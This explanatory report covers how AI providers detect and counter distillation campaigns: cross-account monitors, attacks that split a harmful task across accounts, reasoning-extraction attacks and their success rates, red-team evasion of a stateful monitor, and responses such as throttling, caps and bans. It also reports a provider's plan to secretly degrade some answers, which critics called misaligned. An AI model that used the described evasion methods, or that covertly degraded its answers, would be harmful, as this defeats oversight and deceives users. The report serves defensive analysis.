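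Even in the heavier traffic, one conversation in 101 belonged to an attack, a far higher share than a provider would normally expect. On a service with a million conversations a day, that would be nearly 10,000 attack conversations. Khilar's query monitor had trouble finding 50 accounts among thousands, and this monitor might have similar trouble finding an attack of a few dozen conversations among millions.

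The stateful monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier than the filter. Brown and colleagues counted the attacker's harmful steps before the first refusal and compared the 99th percentile, which reflects the slowest detections. With 100 benign conversations per attack conversation, this was 25.4 steps for the stateful monitor and 37.2 for the filter. Missed campaigns were assigned a detection time equal to the full length of the attack, so some of the improvement may come from catching campaigns that the filter missed. At this setting, the stateful monitor caught 85.0% of campaigns and the filter caught 68.3%.

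Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, producing more than 100,000 attacks from 1,159 user IDs. They could see the monitor's scores and clusters, which a real attacker normally couldn't. They found that differences in wording could scatter one attack across neighbouring clusters and delay the review, and that ambiguous conversations could stay in a cluster's memory too long and cause false positives. In response, the researchers made the monitor check several related clusters for each request and keep shorter, better-sorted lists of evidence.

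Unexpectedly, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks. People developing a jailbreak tend to try many variants, often from different accounts, and the variants end up in the same cluster. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity accumulated in other sessions, while a longer history within one conversation helped only up to a point. Brown and colleagues say that an attacker who works hard enough at disguising the pieces can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

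Because the benign traffic in these tests was mostly ordinary software work and web browsing, few of the harmless conversations would have looked much like pieces of an attack. A provider with many cybersecurity customers would find attacks harder to detect, because its honest customers scan networks and check passwords every day.

### When honest customers need the same pieces

Suppose three accounts each ask for a different piece of software. One attacker might control all three and combine the pieces, or the accounts might belong to three strangers who each need one piece. If the requests, account details and timing are the same in both cases, the provider's records are identical, and no model, however intelligent, can use them to tell the cases apart.

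*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calculates how well a monitor can catch a harmful task split across accounts. The paper makes assumptions that favour the provider. Its monitor has every request the provider has received, has an exact record of which accounts its evidence links, and can perfectly identify which piece of the task each request would supply. The only information it lacks is who combines the answers.

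The monitor can still stop an attack by blocking one necessary piece of the task. Since it can't tell the attacker's request for that piece from an honest one, it has to treat them alike. If 12 honest customers request the piece, blocking the attacker with certainty means blocking all 12, and blocking the attacker half the time means blocking six of them on average. A sensible provider would block the necessary piece that the fewest honest customers request.

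Under these conditions, the lowest attack success rate that any monitor can achieve is

max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*).

Here *B* is the average number of honest requests for the pieces the provider blocks during one campaign. *D* is the total, over all harmful tasks, of honest requests for each task's least-requested piece.

For example, suppose a provider wants to prevent two harmful tasks. The first needs three pieces, which have 40, 25 and 12 honest requests. The second needs two, which have 30 and 8. The least-requested piece of each task has 12 and 8 honest requests respectively, so *D* = 20. Blocking all 20 of these requests stops both tasks. If the provider is willing to block only five of them on average, the attacker succeeds 75% of the time.

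The monitor can reach this limit by making one random choice for each campaign and applying it to every task. With probability *B*/*D*, it blocks everyone who asks for the chosen pieces, and otherwise it blocks nobody. In the example, it would block all 20 honest requests a quarter of the time. No provider would want to run a service this way, but no other rule can lower the attacker's success rate further for the same number of blocked requests.

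The formula rests on several assumptions:

- The attacker tries to get each piece only once and can't complete the task without them.
- Each honest request supplies a piece of only one harmful task.
- Nothing in the provider's records, including the age or past behaviour of an account, makes the attacker's request more suspicious than an honest request for the same piece.
- The provider knows how many honest requests to expect for each piece, or at least which piece of each task has the fewest.

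The assumption about the provider's records is the most important. If those records linked the attacker's accounts through a shared payment card, for example, the formula would no longer apply, and the monitor could do better.

Like the limit from Sun and colleagues, Khilar's *α*/*π* limit depends on how often honest customers do what an attacker would do. Khilar's limit concerns weeks in which a group of honest users happens to look the same as a campaign, while the limit from Sun and colleagues concerns individual requests.

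### How many honest requests the provider has to block

To measure the limit, Sun and colleagues built 91 programming tasks related to cyberattacks. Together, the tasks need 365 pieces, about four each. AI models wrote 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces, and the researchers ran automated tests to confirm that the answers did the same job. They kept only tasks for which every piece had at least ten such requests.

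Adding up the requests for the least-requested piece of each task gives *D* = 1,998, an average of about 22 per task. To stop every attack, the provider would have to block 1,998 of the 11,393 harmless requests, or 17.54%. If it were willing to block only 1%, *B* would be about 114, and the attack success rate would be

1 − 114/1,998 ≈ 94%.

Halving the success rate would require blocking about 8.8%.

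Stopping every harmful task would affect many honest requests because a typical task has only four pieces. If honest customers asked for all the pieces equally often, blocking one piece per task would affect 91/365 of their requests, or about 25%. Choosing the least popular pieces reduces this to 17.54%. The share would fall further if several harmful tasks needed the same piece, since blocking that piece would stop them all. When Sun and colleagues merged pieces so that tasks shared 80% of them, stopping every task affected 13.41% of honest requests.

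These percentages leave out customers who ask for something unrelated. In two of the researchers' simulations, requests for the pieces made up 4.99% and 0.061% of all benign traffic. At those shares, blocking 17.54% of them would affect about 0.9% and 0.01% of benign requests overall. Counting unrelated traffic lowers the percentage, but the monitor still blocks the same requests, and a security engineer who needs the pieces could still lose about one request in six. The smaller overall figure might be acceptable for some very dangerous tasks.

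A provider can protect against split tasks while blocking far fewer harmless requests if honest customers form stable groups that it can recognise. Suppose all the harmless requests for a piece come from one company's established account, while the attacker uses a new account. The provider could choose one piece of each task and refuse the first request for it from any account it doesn't recognise. The company would lose one request and then continue as usual, but the attacker would not get the piece. With 91 tasks, the provider would block 91 requests out of 11,393, or about 0.8%, and no attack would succeed on a single attempt, though repeated attempts weaken the defence.

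Real customers would probably fall between these extremes. Sun and colleagues also assigned the harmless requests to groups at random, in hundreds of ways, and used a similar rule that blocked 1% of them. The attack success rate had a median of 80% and ranged from 36% to 91% in the middle 90% of cases. A provider's success at catching these attacks could thus depend heavily on how regular its honest customers are, which the provider can measure but outsiders can't.

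The researchers also tested eight practical monitors on a smaller part of the data. They allowed each monitor to block at most 1% of the harmless requests for the pieces and 0.5% of unrelated requests. The best monitor that stayed within both limits still let 97.64% of attacks succeed. Some others stopped a few more attacks but blocked too many legitimate requests.

Recognising the pieces better wouldn't have solved the problem. The researchers gave one monitor the correct label for the piece in every request. It stopped every attack when it combined requests from all accounts, but it also blocked 22.34% of the harmless requests for the pieces. When it kept a separate record for each account, much as Magnet does, it blocked no harmless requests but missed every attack, because the attacker used a new account for each piece.

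### Why the two studies reach different results

One of the eight practical monitors was adapted from the monitor by Brown and colleagues, and it blocked nothing. It was a poor test of the original design, so this is weak evidence against their results. To keep costs down, Sun and colleagues used a judge with only two billion parameters. It could read the current request and at most four earlier ones, each cut to 400 characters. In nearly all the harmless requests for the pieces, the first 400 characters were background information, so the actual question was cut off. The original monitor used a stronger model that could read parts of the agents' conversations, including what the agents had done.

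The mathematical limit is a better reason for caution because it doesn't depend on the quality of the judge. It also applies to the original monitor whenever an attacker's requests look like those of honest customers. In the tests by Brown and colleagues, they usually looked different, because the pieces of each attack had a common target that left traces in their content, and most of the benign traffic was about something else. A cluster of suspicious conversations was therefore good evidence of an attack. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, such a cluster could contain dozens of honest requests for every one from the attacker.

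The two false positive rates also have different denominators. The 1.47% that Brown and colleagues report is a share of all benign conversations, while the 1% limit in the other study applies only to honest requests for the same pieces. If such requests made up 0.061% of benign traffic, a monitor that refused all of them and no other benign requests would have an overall false positive rate of 0.061%. A service with a low overall rate may therefore have a very high one for the customers whose work most resembles an attack.

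A monitor that groups requests across accounts should work best against attacks whose pieces few honest people need. For example, if several accounts ask about weaknesses in one obscure model of industrial controller within a few days, refusing them would inconvenience hardly anyone. But when the pieces are as common as reading a log file or sending an email, thousands of developers will ask for them every day, and grouping the requests won't reveal which developer is an attacker.

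It isn't clear how many real attacks fall into each category. Security competitions and invented programming tasks are useful for testing because researchers can automatically check whether an attack succeeded, but they may be easier or harder to split than the tasks real attackers care about. Sun and colleagues caution that their groups and harmless requests don't show how common such patterns are in real traffic. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the sustained activity gave Anthropic a clue that neither study relied on.

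Sun and colleagues also calculated that a monitor given a list of which accounts were sharing answers could stop every attack in their tests without blocking any honest requests. It would refuse only the request that would complete a harmful task. A provider gets closer to this when payment details or timing link the accounts, or when identity checks make new accounts harder to obtain.

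## What can a provider do once it suspects a campaign?

A provider usually has to respond before it can be sure a campaign exists. Banning the accounts stops them at once, but does serious harm if they belong to ordinary customers. Watching them for another week harms almost nobody, but lets a real campaign keep collecting answers. Several other responses fall between these two.

| Response | What it costs the attacker | What it costs a customer wrongly suspected |
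|---|---|---|
| Watching | Nothing yet | Some privacy |
| Human review | Nothing until the reviewer decides | A stranger may read the customer's requests |
| Usage cap | More accounts, or a slower campaign | Work stops at the cap |
| Charging for blocked requests | Money for every failed attempt | A bill for requests that got no answer |
| Withholding or summarising reasoning | Some of the best training data | Less insight into how the model reached its answer |
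| Altering answers | Worse training data, perhaps unnoticed | Worse answers, perhaps unnoticed |
| Ban | The accounts, until the operator replaces them | All access, sometimes for a whole company |

How sure the provider needs to be depends on these costs. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged account belongs to a campaign, *G* the benefit of the response if it does, and *L* the harm if it doesn't. On average, the response does more good than harm when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which means

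*p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*).

In the earlier example of a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of legitimate accounts, only about one flagged account in twelve belonged to the campaign. Banning every flagged account therefore makes sense only if the benefit of stopping one campaign account is more than 11 times the harm of banning an innocent customer. A second automated check is much easier to justify because it does almost no harm to innocent customers. Providers cannot measure these benefits and harms exactly, but severe responses need better evidence than mild ones.

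### Watching before acting

A provider may want to keep watching because its first list of suspects is probably incomplete. When an early version of Khilar's query monitor raised an alarm, 94% to 100% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the planted campaign, but the monitor had found only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts. In a campaign of 50 accounts, that would be 6 to 16. Banning those accounts immediately would leave at least 34 running and alert the operator.

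But a campaign can collect many answers while the provider waits. Alibaba's campaign against Claude averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day, so another week of watching would have let it collect over 11 million more.

A human reviewer can often recognise an innocent explanation that a monitor misses. For example, ten accounts sending standard maths questions might belong to a software company that is comparing models. Khilar therefore recommends human review before any enforcement. But review is slow. The monitor in the earlier example flagged 10,890 accounts in total, and checking them at ten minutes each would take 1,815 hours, or about a year of one person's work.

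OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week over suspected distillation, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). Once OpenAI confirms a violation, it acts against the whole network of accounts. At that volume, its reviewers presumably judge groups rather than individual accounts. This saves time, but one mistake about a group could affect hundreds of customers.

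### Slowing accounts at random

A provider can also test whether accounts are working together by interfering with them. Khilar proposes slowing down a group of suspected accounts during randomly chosen periods and checking whether their work moves to other accounts. A program that distributes one party's requests will tend to switch accounts when some become slow. Unrelated customers won't react, because they don't know that a stranger's account has slowed down.

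Suppose the test lasts twelve weeks and the provider randomly picks six of them for throttling, which it can do in 924 ways. The provider measures how much busier the other accounts were in the throttled weeks than in the rest, then calculates the same difference for each of the 924 possible choices. If throttling had no effect on the other accounts, there would be less than a 1% chance that the actual choice gave one of the nine largest differences.

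This calculation depends only on the provider's random choice of weeks, which an attacker can't influence. A patient attacker can, however, influence the past traffic that Khilar's query monitor relies on.

In simulations with WildChat traffic, the throttling test caught every campaign that reassigned its throttled work. It also gave a positive result 82% to 98% of the time for legitimate teams with failover, software that avoids interruptions by switching to another account when one becomes slow or unavailable. Like the timing evidence, the test therefore shows only that accounts share work, not what the work is for.

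It is also slow and disruptive. Twelve weekly periods take about three months, roughly as long as Alibaba needed to collect its 151 million exchanges, and any legitimate account in the suspected group gets worse service for much of that time. The 150-millisecond delays described earlier would disrupt customers far less, but they work only if a program waits for one answer before sending its next request.

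The throttling test can also miss a campaign that moves to another company's service. The NSA, CISA and FBI say distillers' software makes this move automatically when a provider tries to block it.

### Caps, warnings and charges

A usage cap on suspected accounts slows a campaign without ending anyone's access. Suppose a provider suspects 500 accounts that each send 400 requests a day, 200,000 in total. A daily cap of 50 requests per account would reduce this to 25,000. To make up the difference, the operator would need about 440 more accounts that the provider doesn't suspect. An honest customer would lose as many requests as a distiller, but would see the cap and could ask the provider to lift it.

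Some caps apply to everyone. The Hans India's *Anthropic Sets Weekly Limits on Claude AI to Curb Misuse, Maintain Reliability* describes weekly limits Anthropic introduced for paying Claude subscribers in August 2025, partly to discourage account sharing and reselling. Anthropic expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of users. Subscribers to the more expensive plans could buy more use at ordinary API prices, so a reseller could continue past the limit but would lose the discount that makes subscriptions worth sharing.

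A provider can also send a warning. Landymore's *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning* describes emails that OpenAI sent in 2024 to people who seemed to be probing a new model's hidden reasoning. OpenAI warned them that they could lose access to the model if they committed further violations. Some recipients claimed that just using the word "reasoning" had triggered the warning. A warning gives an honest customer a chance to change a prompt before losing access, but an attacker can also learn from it which account to abandon.

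Charging for blocked requests makes failed attempts more expensive. Suppose a prompt costs *c* to process, an answer costs a further *a*, and the provider blocks a fraction *b* of the customer's requests. If it charges for blocked prompts, the customer's average cost for each answer received is

*a* + *c* / (1 − *b*).

If a provider charges 0.2 cents for each prompt, including blocked ones, and 1 cent for each answer, a customer whose requests all succeed pays 1.2 cents per answer. A distiller with 99% of its requests blocked pays 21 cents per answer, because it needs 100 prompts to get one. A million answers therefore cost the distiller $210,000, instead of the $12,000 it would pay if blocked prompts were free.

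The charge makes almost no difference to most honest customers. A customer with one request in a thousand blocked would pay about 0.02% more. A customer with half of their requests wrongly blocked would pay 1.4 cents per answer, but would probably be more upset about the missing answers than the price. The charge does little to discourage an operator who pays with a stolen card.

### Withholding the reasoning

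A provider can withhold reasoning transcripts from all customers without first identifying an attacker. When OpenAI released o1-preview in 2024, it showed customers only a summary of the reasoning, written by another model. According to Landymore, OpenAI admitted that hiding the original reasoning helped it keep a competitive advantage. The developer Simon Willison complained that he could run a complex prompt but not see how the model had evaluated it. When a model gives a wrong answer, a developer can use the reasoning to find out whether it misread the question or made a mistake later, but a summary may leave that out.

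Hiding a model's exact reasoning may hinder a distiller less than providers hope. OpenAI trained two versions of the same student model on a teacher model's programming and defensive cybersecurity work. One version's training data included the teacher's exact reasoning, while the other's included only what a customer normally sees: the final response, a summary of the reasoning and the teacher's tool use.

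After initial training, the student trained on the exact reasoning usually did better. OKdiario reports that after further training, it was ahead only when the researchers let it use the most computing they tested. With less computing, the student trained on summaries did better. OpenAI still concluded that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. That may be true, but the result also suggests that a distiller can do quite well with summaries.

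Even when a provider hides a model's reasoning, the model may need to refer back to that reasoning later in a conversation. OpenAI sends the reasoning to the customer's software in an encrypted block, which the software returns with the next request. The customer can't read the block, and OpenAI doesn't have to store it. But because the block leaves OpenAI's servers, OpenAI also has to control where it will accept the block again and what the model may reveal from it.

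### The campaign against OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' "protected reasoning", its name for the transcripts it withholds. The activity began at a low volume on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw more than 4,000 users send 16,000 requests that fitted a known extraction pattern. It then found related prompts from a cluster of more than 15,000 users, and had fully disrupted the activity by 28 July, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*.

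The 4,000 users averaged fewer than four of these requests each over the two days, so a usage cap would have been almost useless. OpenAI could connect them because their prompts had something in common, and searching for related prompts produced a list nearly four times as long. The total was tiny compared with the campaigns against Claude, but reasoning is more valuable than ordinary answers, and the volume was rising quickly when OpenAI stepped in.

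OpenAI attributed a core cluster of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but said it was unclear whether all the operators belonged to one group. This is a narrower claim than saying that Moonshot ran the campaign. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI didn't say how many of the users had links to Moonshot, which models they targeted or how often they succeeded. OpenAI described the 16,000 requests as attempts that were "not necessarily successful", so some may not have produced a stolen transcript.

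OpenAI banned or restricted fraudulent accounts and made it harder to sign up for new ones. It closed a pathway through which someone who already had another user's encrypted reasoning could recover its contents. It also added checks that run while the model is producing output and hold back anything that might expose reasoning. Finally, it strengthened the separation between users, organisations and model families, so that encrypted reasoning from one is harder to use in another.

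Independent security researchers had found related weaknesses and reported them to the company. Tom's Hardware reports that they tested OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July and could no longer repeat the attacks after the companies acknowledged the report. Their paper, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, is better evidence for the repairs than the companies' assurances, although it covers only the attacks the researchers knew about.

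In November, OpenAI published results from its own tests of newer safeguards. Automated attackers that adapted to the model's responses tried to recover reasoning from an earlier request. On average, they succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

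If each attempt succeeded independently at these rates, an attacker who wanted 1,000 transcripts would previously have needed about 1,850 attempts. The attacker would now go after the reasoning from the current request, which is the easier target, and need about 111,000 attempts. That is 60 times as many, which is a large improvement but smaller than the fall from 54.0% to 0.2%. A monitor should also notice so many failed attempts more easily. But these rates come from OpenAI's own attacks on its own model, and a real attacker may find an attack that OpenAI didn't try.

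### Anthropic's October defences

Anthropic described a similar but broader set of defences on 12 October 2026. It restricted where encrypted reasoning can go, added a classifier for extraction attempts and made it harder for repeat offenders to continue.

KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* describes three restrictions. API accounts created since 31 August can't change certain parts of an earlier conversation when they use Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. Older models, which have weaker protections, can't read reasoning from newer ones. Only the organisation that made a request to Claude Sonnet 5.5 can use the resulting reasoning.

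These restrictions cause extra work for legitimate developers. For example, a developer whose program shortens earlier messages to save money in long conversations may have to change how it does this. According to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*, several developers had to modify their software. OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-6.2. If someone rewrites an earlier message, OpenAI's system discards the reasoning that followed it.

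Anthropic's new classifier has two stages. A common reason for such a design is to save compute, since a lightweight first stage can screen all the traffic and pass anything suspicious to a slower, more accurate second stage. Two stages can also reduce false positives. If the first wrongly flags 2% of legitimate requests and the second wrongly confirms 3% of those, the combined false positive rate is 0.02 × 0.03, or 0.06%. These rates are illustrative, as Anthropic hasn't published figures for the separate stages.

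Anthropic responds to persistent abusers with bans, usage caps and charges. Since 24 September it has charged for some requests that its filters block before the model answers, but only where it estimates that the filter's false positive rate is below 0.1%. It also says it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. At an assumed average price of $5 per million tokens, each trillion would have brought in $5 million.

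#### What does "under 0.1%" mean?

Anthropic's false-positive rate of less than 0.1% is probably a share of legitimate requests. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* ties the rate to the two-stage classifier, which looks for extraction attempts in what customers send, so it shouldn't be read as the share of innocent customers whom Anthropic bans. But The Tribune, KultureGeek, Clubic and The Straits Times all give the rate without a unit, so it could also be a share of conversations. None of them says what kind of legitimate traffic Anthropic used to measure it.

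If the unit is requests, a service with a million legitimate requests a day would wrongly block up to 1,000 of them. An agent that makes 200 requests to complete a task could have up to an 18% chance of at least one wrongful block, assuming that the errors are independent:

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18.

The classifier's errors probably fall mostly on certain kinds of users. A researcher who studies how models reason may have requests blocked every day, while someone writing a tax letter may never have one blocked.

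#### What does the 90–99% reduction show?

Anthropic measured the 90–99% reduction itself, and nobody has audited it independently. The figure refers to the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extract on Anthropic's platform, which Anthropic says is now "10 to 100 times lower" than before. It doesn't cover the final answers, which a distiller can still collect. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it recognises, so if distillers switched to a new method that it missed, the measured drop would look like a success.

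Distillers may have moved to other providers, as Zhipu did when Fable's safeguards stopped it. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic hasn't yet seen an extremely sophisticated and persistent attack on the new defences, and Clubic reports that the company doesn't know how long the defences will last.

A 90% cut in data may also reduce the benefit to the student by much less than 90%. In one of Khilar's experiments, a small student's score on a maths test rose by 15.9 percentage points after training on 10,000 answers and by 7.5 points after training on 1,000, so a tenth of the data produced almost half of the improvement. Khilar used ready-made maths answers rather than reasoning from Claude, so the numbers won't carry over directly, but distillers who can't get many examples probably use the most valuable ones first. A 99% cut would hurt them considerably more.

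### Altering the answers

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American AI companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to reduce what the distillers gain. The agencies list only two other immediate actions: improving detection and sharing information between organisations.

The argument for altering answers is that the operator of a campaign is less likely to notice. After a ban or a refusal, the operator's software can try another account. If the answers are only slightly worse, the operator may spend weeks paying for data that does little to improve the student model. A laboratory that had collected 23 million exchanges and merely suspected that some answers were bad would still have to find out which ones it could trust.

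However, the agencies also say that Chinese companies use sophisticated methods to check answer quality and detect countermeasures. A large laboratory is therefore among the customers most likely to discover the alteration. A small business flagged by mistake probably has no such checks, and may blame itself or conclude that the model isn't very good.

That customer can't appeal because they don't know anything has happened, and so the provider never hears about its mistakes. In the example with 900 correctly flagged accounts and 9,990 wrongly flagged ones, banning them all would bring thousands of complaints within a day. Secretly giving them worse answers might bring almost none, and the provider could go on believing that its monitor worked well.

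The harm from altering answers depends a great deal on the alteration. Leaving out an explanation might only annoy a student, but inserting an error into a program could expose its users to an attack. Relays make the harm worse by passing altered answers on to other people. When Moonshot forwarded its customers' questions to Claude, those customers thought they were using Kimi. Altering answers for Moonshot's accounts would have given worse answers to thousands of these customers, even though Anthropic would have identified the accounts correctly.

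#### Anthropic's short-lived plan

Anthropic tried to introduce a policy of this kind in June 2026, three months before the agencies' advice. In the document accompanying the launch of Claude Fable 5, it said on page 13 that it would degrade answers to prompts that seemed to be "targeting frontier LLM development", and that users wouldn't be able to see this. The policy was aimed at people who wanted Claude's help to build competing models, a wider group than distillers.

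Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that critics of the plan worried academics wouldn't be able to test the model fairly or use it for research in the public interest. Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling" and wrote that a model that secretly becomes less intelligent is "categorically misaligned".

Anthropic gave way by the following evening. It would still downgrade such requests, but visibly, by passing them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Fortune (2026) quotes its promise to users: "You will see this every time it happens." The API would also return a reason when it refused a flagged request. Anthropic kept the restriction itself, citing its ban on using Claude to create competing systems and the risk that foreign adversaries would benefit.

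Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* explains how the visible version works for developers. If a classifier blocks a request, the API can automatically retry it with Opus 4.8 and mark the response to show what happened. Developers who handle the retry themselves get a credit that lowers the cost of resending the prompt. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the refusal includes the kind of rule involved, such as cybersecurity, and a short explanation.

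Making the downgrade visible also helps the provider find errors. A journalist at Understanding AI asked Fable "What is protein?" and saw that the question had triggered a downgrade. This let him publish the mistake, and Fable soon answered the same question normally. If Anthropic had silently given him a worse answer, he might have thought Fable was bad at biology.

#### Answers that are hard to learn from

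Some researchers are trying to make answers less useful for training without making them worse to read. Khilar cites *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* by Diao and colleagues (2026), which uses "seeded generation" to make distillation through several accounts less effective. A language model normally chooses each word partly at random, and a seed is a number that determines those choices.

In a simple version of the idea, the provider calculates the seed from the question and a secret key, which could hurt a distiller while sparing an ordinary customer. Suppose a model solves a maths problem by algebra 70% of the time and by drawing a diagram 30% of the time. A distiller who asks from ten accounts would normally get about seven algebraic answers and three diagrams, and the student model could learn both methods. With the calculated seed, all ten accounts get the same answer, so nine of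 the ten requests are wasted.

A customer who asks the question once is no worse off. Before the provider picks its secret key, there is still a 70% chance of algebra and a 30% chance of a diagram, and neither answer contains a deliberate error, which could justify the word "lossless". The provider also doesn't have to decide who is a distiller, so a false positive can't harm anyone. But someone who asks ten times for a company name will get the same suggestion each time, when they might have wanted different ones.

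This simple version would do nothing about someone who asks each question only once, so the 10,000 tax questions from the beginning would still produce 10,000 different training examples. It also can't remove the basic conflict in selling answers, because a clear and correct explanation that teaches a customer something will usually be useful for training a student model too.

### Closing the accounts

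The sooner a provider bans an account, the more the distiller pays per answer. Anthropic says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, sometimes less than two hours after an operation began. An account sending 860 requests a day, the average for Alibaba's accounts at their busiest, would collect about 72 answers in two hours, compared with nearly 26,000 in a month. Assuming each account costs the operator $10, a ban after two hours rather than a month raises the account cost per answer from about 0.04 cents to about 14 cents.

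Just Security notes that operators have replaced banned accounts within hours, so a provider has to keep banning new ones. OpenAI's weekly enforcement suggests that one round of bans rarely ends a campaign. The provider can also make banned accounts harder to replace by checking new accounts more carefully, as OpenAI did after the July campaign.

Acting within two hours leaves little time to check for mistakes, and a mistaken ban can stop a company's work. On 18 April 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, a Latin American financial technology company. Anthropic's notice mentioned "a high volume of signals" but did not name a rule that Belo had broken, so the suspension may have been unrelated to distillation. Mint's *Fintech CTO slams Anthropic over mass Claude suspensions* reports that staff lost their conversation histories and connections to other software until Anthropic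 restored access and apologised, more than 15 hours after the chief technology officer first complained publicly.

A provider could reduce this kind of harm by closing suspicious accounts in steps. For example, it could immediately cap them at a few requests an hour, which would stop most of the data collection, and ban them only after a reviewer had looked at the group. This would give a distiller a little more time, but a company in Belo's position could still open its old conversations.

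### What other companies can see

A provider that bans every account in a campaign may still be supplying the same operator through another company. Each business in that supply chain has different information.

| Company | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Requests, answers, payments and sign-ups on its own API | Who is using its model through a cloud platform or relay |
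| Cloud platform | Its customers' payments, rented servers and use of models from several developers | What the same customers do on the developers' own APIs |
| Reseller or routing service | Which of its customers sent each request, and to which model | What those customers do through other services |
| Rival provider | The part of the campaign aimed at its own models | Requests to its competitors |

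Suppose a developer finds that 500 fraudulent accounts have used the same long, unusual prompt. It bans the accounts, and their operator moves to a cloud platform under another name. The cloud company knows who pays for the new account but has no reason to suspect its requests. If the developer shares the prompt, the cloud company can search for it and close the account. The cloud company wouldn't need to send its customers' conversations to the developer, so this could fit with Amazon's promise not to share them.

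Security companies call such clues indicators of compromise. Network addresses and email domains can also be indicators. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI shares indicators with other model providers. After the July campaign, OpenAI also worked with outside companies to disrupt accounts whose activity had moved through their services, and shared its findings with government channels and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

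Every company that serves a model also needs the same technical protections. OpenAI could fix a weakness in its own API and still lose reasoning through a partner that hadn't applied the fix. Tom's Hardware says that OpenAI's next step was to give models on partners' platforms the same protection as its own products, so the work wasn't finished by the end of September.

A provider can't safely share indicators with every reseller. A legitimate reseller can tell the provider which customer is behind a suspicious pattern, so that the reseller's other customers aren't banned too. But Anthropic believes that MiniMax set up its own relay through a shell company. Sharing indicators with a business like that would show the operator which accounts and prompts to change.

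Competition law may also limit what rivals tell each other. The Slop News' *AI rivals unite against Chinese model theft* reports, citing unnamed people familiar with the discussions, that AI companies weren't sure what antitrust guidance allowed them to share and wanted the government to clarify it. The concern is plausible because competitors who agree on which customers to refuse could look like a cartel, although a list of attackers' prompts is ordinary security information. The article adds that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a centre where companies could exchange such information, partly because of distillation.

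Sharing can also spread mistakes. If one provider wrongly lists a university's network address, others may block the same students, and each new block could seem to confirm the first. Companies can reduce this risk by sending the evidence with the indicator and treating a match as a reason to investigate. After the suspension at Belo, its chief technology officer advised other companies never to depend on a single AI provider. Belo already had access to Google's Gemini as a backup, but a backup is only useful if the second provider doesn't automatically copy the first one's bans.

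## What does cross-account monitoring cost in customer privacy?

Cross-account monitoring reduces customers' privacy somewhat because a provider can find a pattern that takes weeks to appear only if it keeps some data for that long. It can keep less by storing a few numbers in place of a conversation, or by leaving the conversation on the customer's own servers, but either choice makes some campaigns harder to find or some mistakes harder to correct.

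The weak campaign described earlier takes about nine weeks to trigger an alarm. If the provider deletes text after 30 days, more than half of the campaign's text is gone by then. A reviewer can read only the last month of requests and can't check how the campaign began.

### What a monitor has to remember

What a monitor remembers can range from whole conversations to a single weekly count.

| What the provider keeps | What a monitor can find with it | What it reveals about customers |
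|---|---|---|
| Full text | Almost anything the requests can show, including pieces of a split task | Everything they wrote, including other people's secrets |
| Embeddings | Accounts with similar questions | The subject, and sometimes the exact words |
| Classifier scores | Accounts that often come close to a rule | That a filter once found them suspicious |
| Metadata | Shared cards and addresses; accounts that take turns | Who they are, where they connect from and when they work |
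| Aggregate counts | A sudden rise in one subject | Very little, if the groups are large |

Stored embeddings need much the same protection as stored text. An embedding is a list of several hundred numbers that means nothing to a person, but Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues showed in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) that software can often turn it back into words. Their program guesses a text, computes the guess's embedding, compares it with the stored one and corrects the guess, repeatedly. It recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly, as well as patients' full names from embeddings of clinical notes. Longer texts are harder to recover word for word, and the program needs access to the embedding model, but a provider has that access and someone who broke into its systems might too.

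A provider can reveal less by adding embeddings together. In Khilar's query monitor, an account's fingerprint is a set of running totals, so the provider could add each query to the totals and then delete the query. The individual questions would be hard to separate after 33 queries, but after only one, the totals carry much of the same information as that query's embedding. Even when the questions are hard to separate, the fingerprint can show that someone asks mostly about bankruptcy.

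One version of the monitor also needs 12 weeks of history, because Khilar sets its alarm threshold from the eight preceding weeks and compares each of those with the four before it. The provider needs to keep only the scores and some averages from those weeks, not the conversations. But if it deletes the conversations and later changes its embedding model, it can't recalculate the old figures.

### How long providers keep ordinary traffic

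OpenAI and Anthropic keep most API traffic for about a month. The table gives OpenAI's terms from *Your data* as of 23 November 2026, Anthropic's undated standard terms from *How long do you store my organization's data?*, and Google's terms from its Gemini API usage policies as of 2025.

| Provider | Ordinary prompts and answers | Suspicious ones |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs | Longer if the law requires it, or to protect OpenAI or others from harm |
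| Anthropic | Deleted within 30 days | Up to two years; classifier scores up to seven years |
| Google | 55 days | Authorised staff may assess them |

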